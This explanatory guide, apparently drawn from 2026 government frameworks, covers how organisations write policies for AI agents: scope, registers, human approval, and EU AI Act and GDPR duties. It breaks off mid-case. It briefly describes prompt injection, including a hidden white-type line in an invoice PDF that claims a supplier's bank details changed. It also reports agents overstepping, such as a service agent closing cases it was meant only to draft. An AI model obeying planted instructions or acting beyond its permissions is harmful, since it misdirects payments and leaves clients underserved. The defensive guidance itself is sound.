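# Organisational policies for AI agents: permitted uses, authorised builders and human approval

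## What AI agents are and what an internal policy on them decides

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out steps towards a goal, with tools that act on other systems. It can send an email, change a customer record, run code or make a payment, whereas a plain chatbot only produces text for a person to act on. An agent policy is an organisation's internal rules on what agents may do, who may build them, who is accountable for them, and when a person must approve an action before the agent takes it.

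This is a working definition, since no consensus exists. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), instead lists common features: some independent planning, decision-making and action over several steps, towards a goal set by a user. Software agents are not new, and many follow fixed rules, but in the agents that now concern policy writers, a language model decides what to do. Nobody writes out all of these agents' steps in advance, so an organisation has to govern a range of possible behaviour rather than a known procedure.

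### The parts of an agent

A finance office that receives a few hundred supplier invoices a month might set up an agent to process them. A large language model reads each invoice and works out what to do next. Its instructions, written in ordinary English, are to match the invoice to a purchase order, pay it if the two agree, and pass any mismatch to a clerk. Memory carries information from one step or one day to the next, such as a note that a supplier disputes its last bill. Separate tools let the model open the invoice inbox, search the purchase orders and enter payments in the banking system. Permissions set what the agent can do with each tool. For example, it may be allowed to read messages but not delete them, and to pay up to £5,000.

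When an invoice arrives, the model reads it, calls the search tool to find the matching order, compares the amounts and calls the payment tool. It uses the result of each step to choose the next one. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) describes this as a cycle of perceiving, reasoning and acting.

Instructions and permissions can look alike in writing, but they work differently. The model may misread or lose track of an instruction such as "Never pay more than £5,000", whereas the same limit set in the banking system blocks any larger payment whatever the model does.

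Suppose the model misreads a digit in a supplier's bank account number. If a clerk had asked a chatbot for the number, the clerk might still catch the error by checking the supplier's file. The agent makes the payment itself, and by the time anyone checks, the office has to recover the money from a stranger. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* also distinguishes generative AI, which can describe a task, from agentic AI, which can attempt it.

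Mistakes can also spread from one step to the next. In a supply-chain example from IMDA, a model makes up a stock figure, and later steps order far too much or too little because of it. An agent with correct facts can still exceed its authority, for example by paying a genuine invoice without the sign-off that company procedure requires.

The clerk's job also changes. Digital NSW's *AI agent usage and deployment guidance* (2025), written for public agencies in New South Wales, describes a shift from completing tasks to managing agents.

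### Action-space and autonomy

How much harm an agent can do, and how easily, depends on its action-space and its autonomy, which IMDA treats as separate properties. Action-space is the set of actions an agent can take, given its tools and what it is permitted to do with them. Autonomy is how far the agent decides its own steps without human involvement.

An agent confined to a sandbox, an isolated area from which it cannot affect any other system, has a small action-space. The action-space is larger if the agent can read internal databases, and larger still if it can write to them or reach outside services. Computer-use agents have the largest action-space. They scroll, click and type as an employee would, so they can do whatever a person could do with the same computer and browser. An agent's autonomy depends partly on whether its instructions prescribe a detailed procedure or tell it to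 use its own judgement, and partly on how often a person steps in.

The two properties vary independently, as IMDA illustrates with an agent for software engineering:

| | Smaller action-space | Larger action-space |
|---|---|---|
| **Less autonomy** | Sees lists of files but needs approval to read a particular one; cannot write to files or use the web | Browses the web and changes files, but only with approval at each step or under a fixed procedure |
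| **More autonomy** | Searches and reads any file to diagnose a fault; cannot write to files or reach external systems | Browses the web, writes code, runs tests and releases features and fixes independently |

The agent at the lower left works unsupervised. It cannot damage the code because it cannot write to it, but it may still read something confidential. The agent at the upper right could do serious damage, and the safeguard is a procedure or a person's attention at each step. An organisation worried about an agent can therefore take away a tool or add an approver, though the second remedy is only as reliable as the approver. In IMDA's scheme of risk factors, the scope of an agent's actions affects how bad a failure would be, and its autonomy affects how likely one is.

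Organisations can misjudge which actions an agent's tools allow it to take. The Government of Canada describes a failure in which a service agent was supposed only to draft replies and route cases, but some reply and routing actions in the ticketing system also marked a case as closed. During a surge in requests, the agent began closing cases, some clients received incomplete service, and employees had to reopen the cases.

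### Levels of human involvement

IMDA divides human involvement into four levels:

1. Agent proposes, human operates. A person reviews and approves every action.
2. Agent and human collaborate. The agent needs approval at significant steps, such as writing to a database or making a payment, and the person can take over or pause it at any time.
3. Agent operates, human approves. The agent works alone until something fails or it reaches a critical step, such as a payment over a set limit or the deletion of a database, and only then needs approval.
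4. Agent operates, human observes. The agent needs no approval as it works, though someone may audit its actions afterwards.

In the invoice office, the second level would have a clerk approve every payment, and the third only the large ones.

The Government of Canada defines four levels of autonomy, using meeting scheduling as an example. At the first level, assistive, software suggests times, and a person chooses one and sends the invitations. At the second, semi-autonomous, the system proposes a time and drafts an invitation for approval. At the third, high autonomy, an employee asks for a meeting with three colleagues next week, and the system books it, logs what it did and notifies the employee. At the fourth, adaptive autonomy, the system continuously monitors the participants' availability, proposes or makes changes within set limits, and refers exceptions to a person.

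The levels of the two scales are not equivalent, because IMDA ranks agents by when a person must approve their actions, while the Canadian scale also measures initiative. At the top Canadian level, the system responds to changes nobody has pointed out, but it may still only propose a new time. A policy that refers to "level 3" without naming the scale is therefore ambiguous.

*Mind the Gap* (2026), a comparison of how eleven legal and policy frameworks define agentic AI, goes further and lists a "levels-of-autonomy fallacy" among four recurring failures of definition. One good reason for caution is that an agent at the fourth level may manage a meeting-room calendar or a payment system, and the level doesn't distinguish between them. The agent's action-space therefore needs to be stated along with its level.

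Two shorter labels recur in the guidance. With a human in the loop, the agent cannot take certain actions until a person approves them; DTA gives payments, entitlements and mass notifications as examples. With a human on the loop, the agent acts while a person watches and can intervene. DTA adds a human out of the loop, where people only audit the agent periodically and check samples of its past actions. IMDA's "human observes" could mean either of the last two, but only the first of these lets a person interrupt the agent while it is acting.

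### Least privilege, prompt injection and automation bias

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task requires. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which it wrote with five partner agencies, gives two simple examples of agents with too much access: a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only the requester's, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox.

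A longer scenario in the same guidance shows how excessive access can lead to harm. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts to reduce friction, and reviews those permissions only when it first deploys the agent. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and can do everything the agent can, including changing contracts and approving payments. The logs look legitimate because every entry is recorded under the trusted agent's identity.

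In a prompt injection attack, someone plants text in the material an agent reads to make it follow their instructions instead of its owner's. The Australian Cyber Security Centre gives the example of a phishing email that could cause an agent monitoring an inbox to download malware. In the invoice office, an attacker might send a PDF with a line in white type saying that a supplier's bank details have changed. A clerk would not see the line, but the model could receive it with the rest of the text. Least privilege does not prevent the deception, but it limits the consequences, because an agent without permission to edit bank details cannot change them.

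Automation bias is people's tendency to accept an automated system's output without adequate checking. IMDA links it especially to systems that have performed reliably in the past. A manager who has approved two hundred correct payments may well check the next one less carefully, and that payment could contain an attacker's account number. The Government of Canada describes a more gradual form, in which employees under workload pressure begin to treat an agent's recommendations or rankings as decisions. An approval rule on its own therefore does not show that approvers catch errors, and an organisation has to measure whether they do.

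### Agent policies and provider usage policies

AI suppliers also publish rules, which are easily confused with an agent policy. A provider usage policy sets the terms on which customers may use a supplier's product. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, Klyman's 2024 review of thirty model developers, describes how these policies work. The developer lists the content that users may not generate and the areas in which they may not use the model, and makes the list binding through its terms of service or the model's licence. It can then restrict or ban the accounts of customers who break the rules.

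These rules hardly cover the customer's internal affairs. If the invoice agent pays the wrong supplier, a provider's ban on malware or harassment is irrelevant, and the provider does not know which manager may approve a payment of £20,000. The organisation decides that in its agent policy, which it enforces on its own staff. If the provider prohibits something that the organisation would like to allow, the agent policy does not override the contract.

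### Deployment approval and action approval

In an agent policy, "approval" can mean either of two decisions. Deployment approval is the decision to let an agent go live within stated limits. Action approval is a person's decision on one proposed action while the agent is running.

In a case study from IMDA, Dayos, an automation company headquartered in Singapore, replaced its IT ticketing system with an agent that reads every internal request. Before launch, Dayos scored each type of ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether human review at each step was realistic. Dayos used the scores to place each type in a risk tier, a class of uses that share the same approval and supervision requirements. The tiers determined what the agent could do after launch.

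Action approval applies when, for example, a connection between two systems fails. The agent checks the logs, writes up the probable cause and proposes a fix, but nothing runs until a qualified engineer approves it. For a password reset, the employee who requested it confirms the agent's proposal without an engineer, and a reviewer later audits a cross-section of such cases.

Neither decision can replace the other. Those who approve a deployment see the agent's purpose, tools and test results, but cannot foresee which payment will go wrong six months later. An engineer who approves a single fix is badly placed to ask whether the agent should have access to the system at all. Deployment approvals also become outdated. In the procurement scenario, the attacker profited from permissions that nobody had reviewed since launch.

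### The main guidance documents

In May and June 2026, governments issued the four documents that are the main public guidance for writing or judging an agent policy. Three appear above, and the fourth is the DTA's *Agentic AI addendum to the AI technical standard for Australian Government*, which extends a broader standard on how agencies adopt AI.

| Document | Issuer | Date | Audience | Force |
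|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, version 1.5 | IMDA, Singapore | 20 May 2026 | Organisations deploying agents, whether they build or buy them | Voluntary |
| Careful adoption of agentic AI services | Australian Cyber Security Centre and five partners | 1 May 2026 | Government, critical infrastructure and industry | Recommendations |
| Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence | Government of Canada (Treasury Board Secretariat) | 22 May 2026 | Federal departments and agencies | Practical direction |
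| Agentic AI addendum | DTA, Australia | 4 June 2026 | Australian Government agencies | Best-practice guidance with some "must" criteria |

None of the four is a statute, but they differ in force. Singapore launched the first version of its framework in January 2026. Compliance is voluntary, as the legal publisher Conventus Law notes, though organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards* (Tan, 2026) reports that a Singapore minister told Parliament in October that existing guidelines and regulations apply to agents and that the government was reviewing how to strengthen them.

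The joint cyber guidance comes from six agencies, two in the United States and one each in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. One of the US agencies, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, presented the contents as recommendations in its release notice (CISA, 2026). The guidance covers security, mainly of agents built on large language models, so a policy writer will need other sources on matters such as employment or fairness.

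Canada's guide is advice, but the government's official index of such instruments, *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in government*, also lists the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which sets requirements for federal departments. Anyone considering an agent in one of those departments must find out whether the directive applies.

The Australian addendum is harder to classify as binding or advisory. DTA calls it best-practice guidance, but also expects agencies that explore, develop or use agentic AI to apply it together with the parent standard. The addendum's chapter *Whole of AI lifecycle* divides its criteria into what agencies "must" do and what they "should" do. For example, agencies "must" assign a human to be accountable for an agent's decisions, and "should" set up a software layer to coordinate several agents. An Australian agency would be unwise to treat the "must"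 criteria as optional, while a private company can borrow from either kind.

### The decisions a policy makes

In November 2026, the Singapore minister Jasmin Lau told Parliament that confidence in agents depends on knowing who the agent is, what it may do and who is accountable for it (AsiaOne, *Who answers for AI agents?*, 2026). An organisation has to break those questions into smaller ones and answer them in order, because later answers depend on earlier ones.

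1. Coverage comes first: which software counts as an agent, and whose use of it the policy governs. Official definitions will not settle this. The Government of Canada describes agentic AI in the body of its guide as one or more agents, and in the glossary as multiple agents.
2. Next come the binding rules, meaning the laws and supplier terms that already apply. The policy cannot permit what they forbid.
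3. Within those limits the organisation decides on permitted uses. The finance office might let an agent match invoices and pay small ones.
4. It then names its exclusions, the uses that it forbids to agents permanently or until stated conditions hold. Changing a supplier's bank details could be one.
5. Decisions about people follow. Each agent needs a builder, who creates or configures it, and an owner, the named person who answers for its purpose, conduct and retirement.
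6. Approvals can then go to people who have the standing to give them. The policy settles who allows an agent to go live and which of its actions must wait for an approver.
7. Enforcement covers how the organisation detects breaches, stops an agent and handles the damage. All of this requires knowing which agents exist, which is the purpose of an agent register, a central list of agents with their owners, permissions and status. Singapore's government technology agency, AsiaOne reported, is developing a registry to help public agencies track their agents and the officers responsible for them.

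## Defining which systems and people the policy covers

The scope clause of an agent policy defines which software and people the rules cover. A clause that is too narrow may leave out an agent with access to the organisation's bank account. Staff soon stop asking for permission if the clause is so wide that they need it even for a spelling checker.

Lawmakers have had the same difficulty defining AI, a term at least as unclear as "agent". Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, sets out six requirements for a legal definition. It should not include cases that need no regulation or exclude cases that do. It should also be precise, understandable without expert knowledge, easy to apply with the information people usually have, and flexible enough to survive technical change. Schuett finds that existing definitions of AI fail the most important of these requirements, and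 recommends defining scope by what causes the risk. The requirements were written for laws, but they also suit internal policies.

### Three tests for coverage

The easiest test to apply is the product's name. *Using AI Tools with University Data*, from Southern Methodist University in Texas, lists the data that staff may use with each tool. They may use ChatGPT with private data but not restricted data, and they may not use OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, even with public data. But the university's approval applies only to its own edition of a product, and approving a platform does not approve every feature or integration. The name alone is therefore of little help, because staff must also check the edition, feature and integration.

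A second test is technical design. The State of Oregon's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Usage Policy* (2026) excludes spreadsheet formulas, established statistical methods, dashboards and "if, then" automation, in which predefined triggers start predetermined actions. This test works better for excluding familiar software than for deciding what to include. If a policy covers only software that plans several steps in a loop, it misses a program that asks a model one question and pays a supplier based on the answer. The EU's AI Act does not define "agent". According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), the legislature deliberately defined AI systems by function so that it would not have to update the law whenever designs changed.

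The third test is what the system can do. The University of Kansas' *AI Agents*, an advisory to staff and students, applies to any AI system that can access university networks, view a user's screen or take actions for the user. The State of Oklahoma's *Use of AI Agents and Agentic Systems Standard* classifies agents by their demonstrated and configured capabilities, whatever the supplier calls them. This approach comes closest to what Schuett recommends, because the danger of an agent comes from its abilities. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that risks often emerge when an agent gains new abilities that have little to do with its original purpose.

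The capability test takes more work because someone has to check the settings. The policy should define "able" to include anything a user can switch on without help and exclude anything an administrator has blocked. An organisation can use capability as its rule and still publish a dated list of common products, so that most staff never have to apply the test.

### When a supplier adds actions to a chatbot

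The University of St. Thomas in Minnesota places its AI tools in four tiers. Its *University Artificial Intelligence (AI) Tiers* (2026) bases decisions on a tool's enabled functionality and its authority to operate, "not only vendor or product name". The university expects tools to move between tiers as suppliers or administrators enable new capabilities, such as connections to other systems, which a decision based on the name alone would not reflect.

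A company that approved ChatGPT as a writing aid in January 2026 would have seen it gain agent features later that year. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026) announced in May that workspace agents, which can run entire workflows, were generally available in the product. In June, OpenAI let companies turn on actions in the messaging service Slack, so that ChatGPT could upload files and create reminders there as well as search. OpenAI then introduced dots, which its *Introducing dots* calls "always-on agents". Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, reported that each dot has its own cloud computer with a browser and can use over 4,000 apps.

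Releasebot's *ChatGPT Enterprise/EDU Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a collection of supplier notices, reproduces a 4 November announcement that gave administrators two weeks to opt out of dots before they became available by default on 18 November. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* confirmed on 2 December that dots were on by default in ChatGPT Enterprise.

If the policy identified systems by product name, the January approval would now cover an agent with its own computer. A rule that applies only when the company "deploys" an agent might not cover it either, because nobody at the company deployed it. The policy therefore has to cover a feature from the moment staff can use it. Someone also has to read the supplier's notices and keep new actions off until the company has assessed them. The company can't judge risk from the supplier's default settings. OpenAI turned dots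 on by default but requires an administrator to enable public publishing of websites built in ChatGPT.

### The people covered

The US Department of the Interior (2026) applies its generative AI policy to employees, contractors and affiliates. In *AI Governance Card*, Abiola and Maffeo (2026) extend Maryland's rules on coding assistants to consultants as well, and to people who use, develop or maintain AI systems for state services. Including developers and maintainers matters more for agents, because someone who builds an agent but never runs it can still give it too much access. A manager who buys an agent may neither build nor run it.

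St. Mary's University's *Artificial Intelligence Policy* covers staff, faculty and students, including when they use external AI systems, free or paid, for university responsibilities. Without such wording, an employee could avoid the policy by using a private account.

Contractors need separate treatment. An organisation has good reason to regulate a law firm's agent if the agent opens the organisation's files, but little reason if it only arranges the firm's own meetings. An internal policy does not by itself bind another company, so the contract has to include the rules.

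### Room for experiments

Staff who need full approval for every trial may well experiment in secret, especially since deploying an agent can technically take minutes, as Digital NSW notes. But calling an agent a "pilot" should not exempt it from the policy if it can reach real customers. Oklahoma's standard covers agents from the time an agency requests or pilots them. Oregon requires agencies that build custom AI software, including in Microsoft's agent-building tool Copilot Studio, to do so in a sandbox or development environment that the state's central IT office has approved.

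An internal policy can exempt experiments that cannot reach real data, live systems or people outside the sandbox. For example, the finance office could test its invoice agent with invented invoices, a copy of the purchase-order system containing invented orders, and a dummy payment screen. The agent would have no real passwords and no way to contact anyone outside the sandbox. A few of the invoices should contain hidden instructions, since the Government of Canada recommends testing with "actively adversarial content".

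Real data may still be unsafe after the names are removed. St. Mary's University sees a reasonable risk of re-identification if someone could identify a person by combining the data with other information the university holds, or because a record is statistically unique. For example, someone might recognise a supplier's payment history from the amounts alone.

A trial with ten real suppliers is a small deployment and needs deployment approval. Digital NSW suggests that such pilots start with low-risk work, minimal autonomy and a human in the loop.

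### A draft clause and eight borderline cases

A short scope clause based on these choices might read:

> This policy covers any software that lets an AI model's output determine an action in another system, or lets a model open non-public information by itself, regardless of the product's name, supplier or design. A feature is covered as soon as anyone in our organisation can switch it on. The policy also covers agents that other agents create. It applies to employees and temporary staff who build, configure, buy, supervise or use such software for our work or on our devices, and to contractors whose agents use our accounts, devices, data or systems. Staff may experiment in an approved sandbox with public or invented data once they have registered an owner and an end date. This exemption ends if the agent gains live data, a live account or contact with anyone outside the test.

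The clause does not cover a chatbot that only answers questions, even if it searches the public web. Such a chatbot still needs rules on confidentiality and accuracy, but those belong in a general AI policy. If the chatbot can search the company's files, the clause covers it.

A scheduled script that calls a model is harder to classify. Suppose a script sends each day's complaints to a model every night and saves the summary in a folder. The clause does not cover this script, because it does the same thing whatever the model writes. If the script instead issues a refund whenever the model labels a complaint "justified", the clause applies because the model's output determines the action. The clause would not cover a script that emails the model's reply to every complainant, because the model does not decide whether to send the email. But the reply could promise a customer anything, so the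 first sentence of the clause needs "or the content of a message to anyone outside the organisation" added after "another system".

The clause covers a coding assistant that searches the company's code or runs commands, but not one that only suggests the next line in a file the programmer has open. Many products can do both, so whether one is covered depends on which modes staff can switch on.

The policy covers browser agents, which work in the user's own browser and may be able to use every site the user has logged in to. No one has to install or connect anything on the organisation's side, so the rule has to apply to people when they use the agent. James Madison University, for example, tells its staff and students not to open its course platform or other university systems with an unapproved agentic browser.

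The clause also covers an agent embedded in purchased software, as Oregon's policy does, but the buyer may not know the agent is there or what it can do. Oklahoma requires the supplier to provide a "system card" documenting the agent's capabilities, limitations, testing and known failure modes. A buyer without a state's bargaining power can at least ask for this information at each purchase and renewal. IMDA suggests restricting the agent's access to sensitive data if a supplier cannot offer adequate controls.

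A contractor's agent is covered if it uses the organisation's accounts, devices, data or systems, and otherwise not.

The policy covers a personal agent that an employee installs on a work laptop, even if only to plan a holiday, because the agent can read any data the laptop can access. It does not cover the same agent on the employee's own phone if it is used only for private purposes. IMDA advises against installing OpenClaw on primary work or personal devices that contain sensitive data.

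The policy covers any agent that creates sub-agents, and the sub-agents themselves. Oklahoma requires agencies to document which agents may call on others, what authority each one has and how far it may delegate. A sub-agent that exists for thirty seconds hardly needs its own entry in a register. The parent agent's entry can list the kinds of sub-agent the parent may create and the limits on what they may do.

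### The agent register

The register turns the scope clause into a list of actual agents. This is a possible set of fields, with an invented entry for the invoice agent:

| Field | What to record | Sample entry |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and status | A unique identifier; whether the agent is in test, live, paused or retired | FIN-014; live since 2 November 2026 |
| Purpose | The task, narrowly enough to show when use has spread beyond it | Match supplier invoices to purchase orders, pay those that agree, pass the rest to a clerk |
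| Owner | A named person and a deputy | R. Patel, accounts payable manager; deputy L. Owen |
| Builder | Whoever configured the agent, including any outside firm | T. Green, finance systems analyst |
| Model | Supplier, model and version | Supplier's standard language model, version 4.2, on the company's business account |
| Tools | Every system the agent can use | Invoice inbox, purchase-order search, payment entry |
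| Data | The information it can open, and how sensitive that is | Invoices and orders (internal); supplier bank details (confidential) |
| Permissions | What it can do with each tool | Reads messages but cannot delete them; reads orders; pays existing suppliers up to £5,000; cannot edit bank details |
| Risk tier | The tier and the reason for it | High, because it spends money |
| Approvals | Who allowed it to go live; which actions need an approver | Finance director, 26 October 2026; a clerk approves each payment over £1,000 |
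| Review date | The next review, and what would bring it forward | 26 January 2027, or before any change of model, tools or permissions |

The register should take permissions from the settings of the connected systems, because the builder's description may be wrong. In the Canadian example, a register copied from the design would have listed the service agent as "drafts only", even though it closed cases. Tools and permissions need separate fields because "email" could mean reading one inbox or writing to every customer.

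Governments disagree about how much to register. Oklahoma's central registry includes only agents that can act without a person approving each action, together with more autonomous kinds. Agencies must report changes within five business days. They have ninety days to register agents that were already running and meet the other requirements, or must suspend those agents. Oregon plans to list every application that uses AI, including those still in development. Australian agencies register AI use cases instead and send the list to the Digital Transformation Agency every six months, under its *Strategy and oversight* requirements. A list of use cases cannot replace an agent register, because one use may involve several agents with different permissions. For most organisations, a sensible compromise is to register everything the clause covers and accept a shorter entry for agents that can only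 read or draft.

### Agent sprawl and central identities

IMDA uses the term "agent sprawl" for agents multiplying without central management. The organisation loses track of where its agents came from, and old agents may not work properly with new ones. An abandoned agent may keep its access long after anyone needs it.

The number of agents can grow quickly. Singapore is developing its registry for 150,000 public officers, according to The Star's *Singapore to create a registry of AI agents for 150,000 public officers* (2026). If each officer had three agents, the registry would contain 450,000 entries, too many to maintain by hand. Digital NSW suggests a default quota of three to five agents per owner, unless the agency approves an exemption. A quota limits how many agents one person has to supervise, but the organisation can enforce it only if it can count each owner's agents.

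An organisation can count its agents if it issues their identities centrally. IMDA recommends that each agent have its own identity, tied to a person, a department or a supervising agent, and that one central system issue and track all identities and their permissions. If that system issues identities only to registered agents, a builder who skips registration gets no access for their agent. Oklahoma forbids agents from using shared accounts, or an employee's credentials in place of their own identity.

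If an invoice agent used a clerk's login, the bank's records would attribute every payment to the clerk, and nobody could block the agent without locking out the clerk. Giving the agent its own identity keeps its actions separate in the logs and lets an administrator turn it off without blocking the clerk's access. Separate identities also make staff departures easier to handle. The Government of Canada advises departments to pause, reassign or deactivate a person's agents, including personal ones, when that person leaves, and a central list shows which agents those are.

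Identity systems are not yet fully suited to AI agents. IMDA notes that most of them assume a single, unique individual, and have trouble with an agent that serves several people with different permissions or creates its own sub-agents. Browser agents can avoid central identities entirely because they act through a session the user has already opened. The register will miss some agents, so the organisation also has to look for unregistered ones.

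## Finding the laws and supplier terms that bind the policy

Parts of an agent policy restate duties that the organisation already has and cannot waive. These duties come from legislation, court decisions and its contracts with AI suppliers. Which duties apply depends on what an agent decides, about whom, and where those people are. The organisation therefore has to search for the relevant laws and contract terms separately for each proposed use, starting from a description of that use.

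Suppose an employer in Ireland receives 600 applications for ten customer-support jobs. It wants an agent to read the CVs, look up each applicant online, score everyone out of 100, invite the top forty to interview and email a rejection to the rest. A recruiter will approve the ranked list before any email goes out.

### When the EU AI Act treats a use as high-risk

The AI Act places most of its duties on "high-risk" systems, and a system can become high-risk in two ways. The first is when the AI is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a third-party safety assessment. The second, which matters more for office agents, is through Annex III of the Act, which lists specific uses in eight areas, including employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services such as credit. A use within one of these areas must itself be listed to qualify. Filtering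 job applications and evaluating candidates are both listed.

The recruiter's approval does not take the employer's agent out of this class, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), because a person's involvement does not change what the system is for. The recruitment examples in the guidelines include a tool that ranks candidates for recruiters who are free to override it. The tool is still high-risk because its rankings are a primary input to the recruiters' decisions.

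Article 6(3) of the Act exempts some listed uses that pose no significant risk, such as narrow procedural tasks and preparatory work. The Commission's examples include scheduling interviews, organising the information in CVs into a searchable database, and checking an applicant's professional accreditation against an official register. The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, which means using their personal data to evaluate them automatically, so it doesn't cover an agent that scores applicants.

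The employer also cannot avoid the high-risk classification by dividing the work among several agents, one to extract facts from the CVs, one to score them and one to write the emails. The Commission would assess linked agents as a single system if they serve a high-risk purpose together. An interview scheduler can keep its exemption if it is genuinely separate and does not influence who gets the job.

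These guidelines are a draft, and the European Commission took comments on them until 23 July 2026. Even a final version would not bind anyone, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The guidelines are still the best indication of how regulators will read the Act.

The Act also distinguishes a system's provider, who develops it or markets it under their own name, from its deployer, who uses it. An employer that buys a finished ranking product is a deployer. If it takes a general-purpose agent that was not high-risk and uses it to rank applicants, the European Commission warns that it may take on the provider's much heavier duties, because it has changed the system's intended purpose. The original provider must then normally supply documentation and technical access. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), which amended the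 Act, removes that obligation if the provider has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A clause in the supplier's terms could therefore leave the employer with a provider's duties but without the documentation it needs to meet them.

Employers outside the EU also need to check whether these rules apply to them. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) points out that a US or UK company may be directly subject to the rules if it uses an AI tool to assess candidates based in the EU.

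### What Articles 14 and 26 require, and from when

Article 14 mainly concerns the provider, who must design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, override its output and stop it. The provider must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias (Article 14(4)).

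Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions for use, keep the system's logs for at least six months and, under Article 26(2), assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Under Article 26(7), an employer must inform workers' representatives and affected workers before using such a system in the workplace. Article 26(11) requires the deployer to tell people if the system makes or assists decisions about them. The deployer would therefore have to tell all 600 applicants about the ranking agent.

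*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, criticises the Act for placing the duty concerning automation bias on providers, although design and context also cause the bias. The employer controls much of that context. For example, a recruiter given ten minutes to approve 560 rejections will rely on the scores, even if the supplier's manual clearly warns against it.

These high-risk duties do not yet apply. The amending regulation, in force since 27 July, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. By October 2026 only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025),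 a timeline that its publisher keeps up to date.

The Act will apply to systems already in service before December 2027 only if their design changes significantly after that date, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Launching a ranking agent early to avoid the Act would be an unreliable basis for an employer's policy, because suppliers often replace the models in their agents, and a replacement might well count as a significant change.

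Other parts of the Act already apply. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* stresses that the amendments did not suspend the Act's prohibitions, which have applied since February 2025. One bans systems that infer people's emotions in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons, so the employer should not have an agent rate applicants' enthusiasm from video interviews. Employers must also take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, though since July they have not had to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Since August, providers have had to design AI systems so that people who deal with them directly know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious.

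### Solely automated decisions under the GDPR

The postponement does not affect the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

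A decision can count as "solely" automated even if a recruiter signs it, according to European data protection authorities' 2018 guidelines on automated decisions. Under the guidelines, human oversight must be more than a "token gesture" and must come from someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a similar test in April 2023, in a case brought by drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. Uber replied that employees in its risk team had reviewed the cases. The court found that Uber had not shown that this review was much more than symbolic, so it treated the deactivations as automated decisions.

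In its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score was itself an automated decision if a bank drew strongly on the score. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had scored a loan applicant whom a bank then refused. It argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. Having a person give final approval may therefore not stop a score from counting as an automated decision if the score settles the outcome in practice.

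ActuIA's *HR Tools and Artificial Intelligence* concludes that Article 22 does not directly cover a scoring tool that informs a hiring committee, provided the committee has effective discretion. That seems right, but the employer would have to show that the discretion is real. If its recruiter approves the ranked list without opening any of the 560 applications, a court could easily find that the agent rejected the unsuccessful applicants. Records showing that the recruiter read the applications and sometimes invited someone with a low score would help the employer show real discretion.

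The contract exception is unlikely to help, because a recruiter can read 600 applications. The 2018 guidelines accept that a business may need to remove irrelevant applications automatically when it has tens of thousands of applicants.

The wording of these rules may change, so a policy writer should check the current text. The Commission proposed a revised Article 22 in November 2025, in a separate bill from the AI Act amendments. In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines a decision as solely automated if no person had meaningful involvement in taking it.

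### Additional duties of government bodies

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies when a federal department uses an automated system to make or support an administrative decision, which is one that an official makes under legal powers and that affects someone's rights, privileges or interests. The Government of Canada's guide on agents describes an agent that reviews applications, checks them against eligibility rules and makes recommendations to an official. If the applications are for a benefit, the directive covers that agent even though the official decides. It would not cover an agent that only schedules meetings.

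Before using a system in production, a department subject to the directive must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that places the system at one of four impact levels. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision. The department also has to give notice, explain decisions and tell people how to challenge them. A federal department that wants to rank job applicants should assume that hiring can involve administrative decisions, and consult its lawyers before building anything.

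The Australian Government's addendum on agents contains three "must" criteria. Agencies must make a human accountable for an agent's decisions, maintain human oversight with a human in the loop or on the loop, and explain how the system reaches its decisions. An agency that only audited samples of an agent's past actions would therefore not meet the oversight criterion. The addendum lists measures under each criterion, such as documented escalation paths, but presents most of them as things that compliance "may include", so agencies have some choice of method. Its criteria on managing an agent's memory are only "should" criteria.

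### Liability for what an agent says and does

Organisations are also liable under ordinary law, most of which predates AI. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that a traveller could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the discount within 90 days. The reply linked to a page that ruled out such claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

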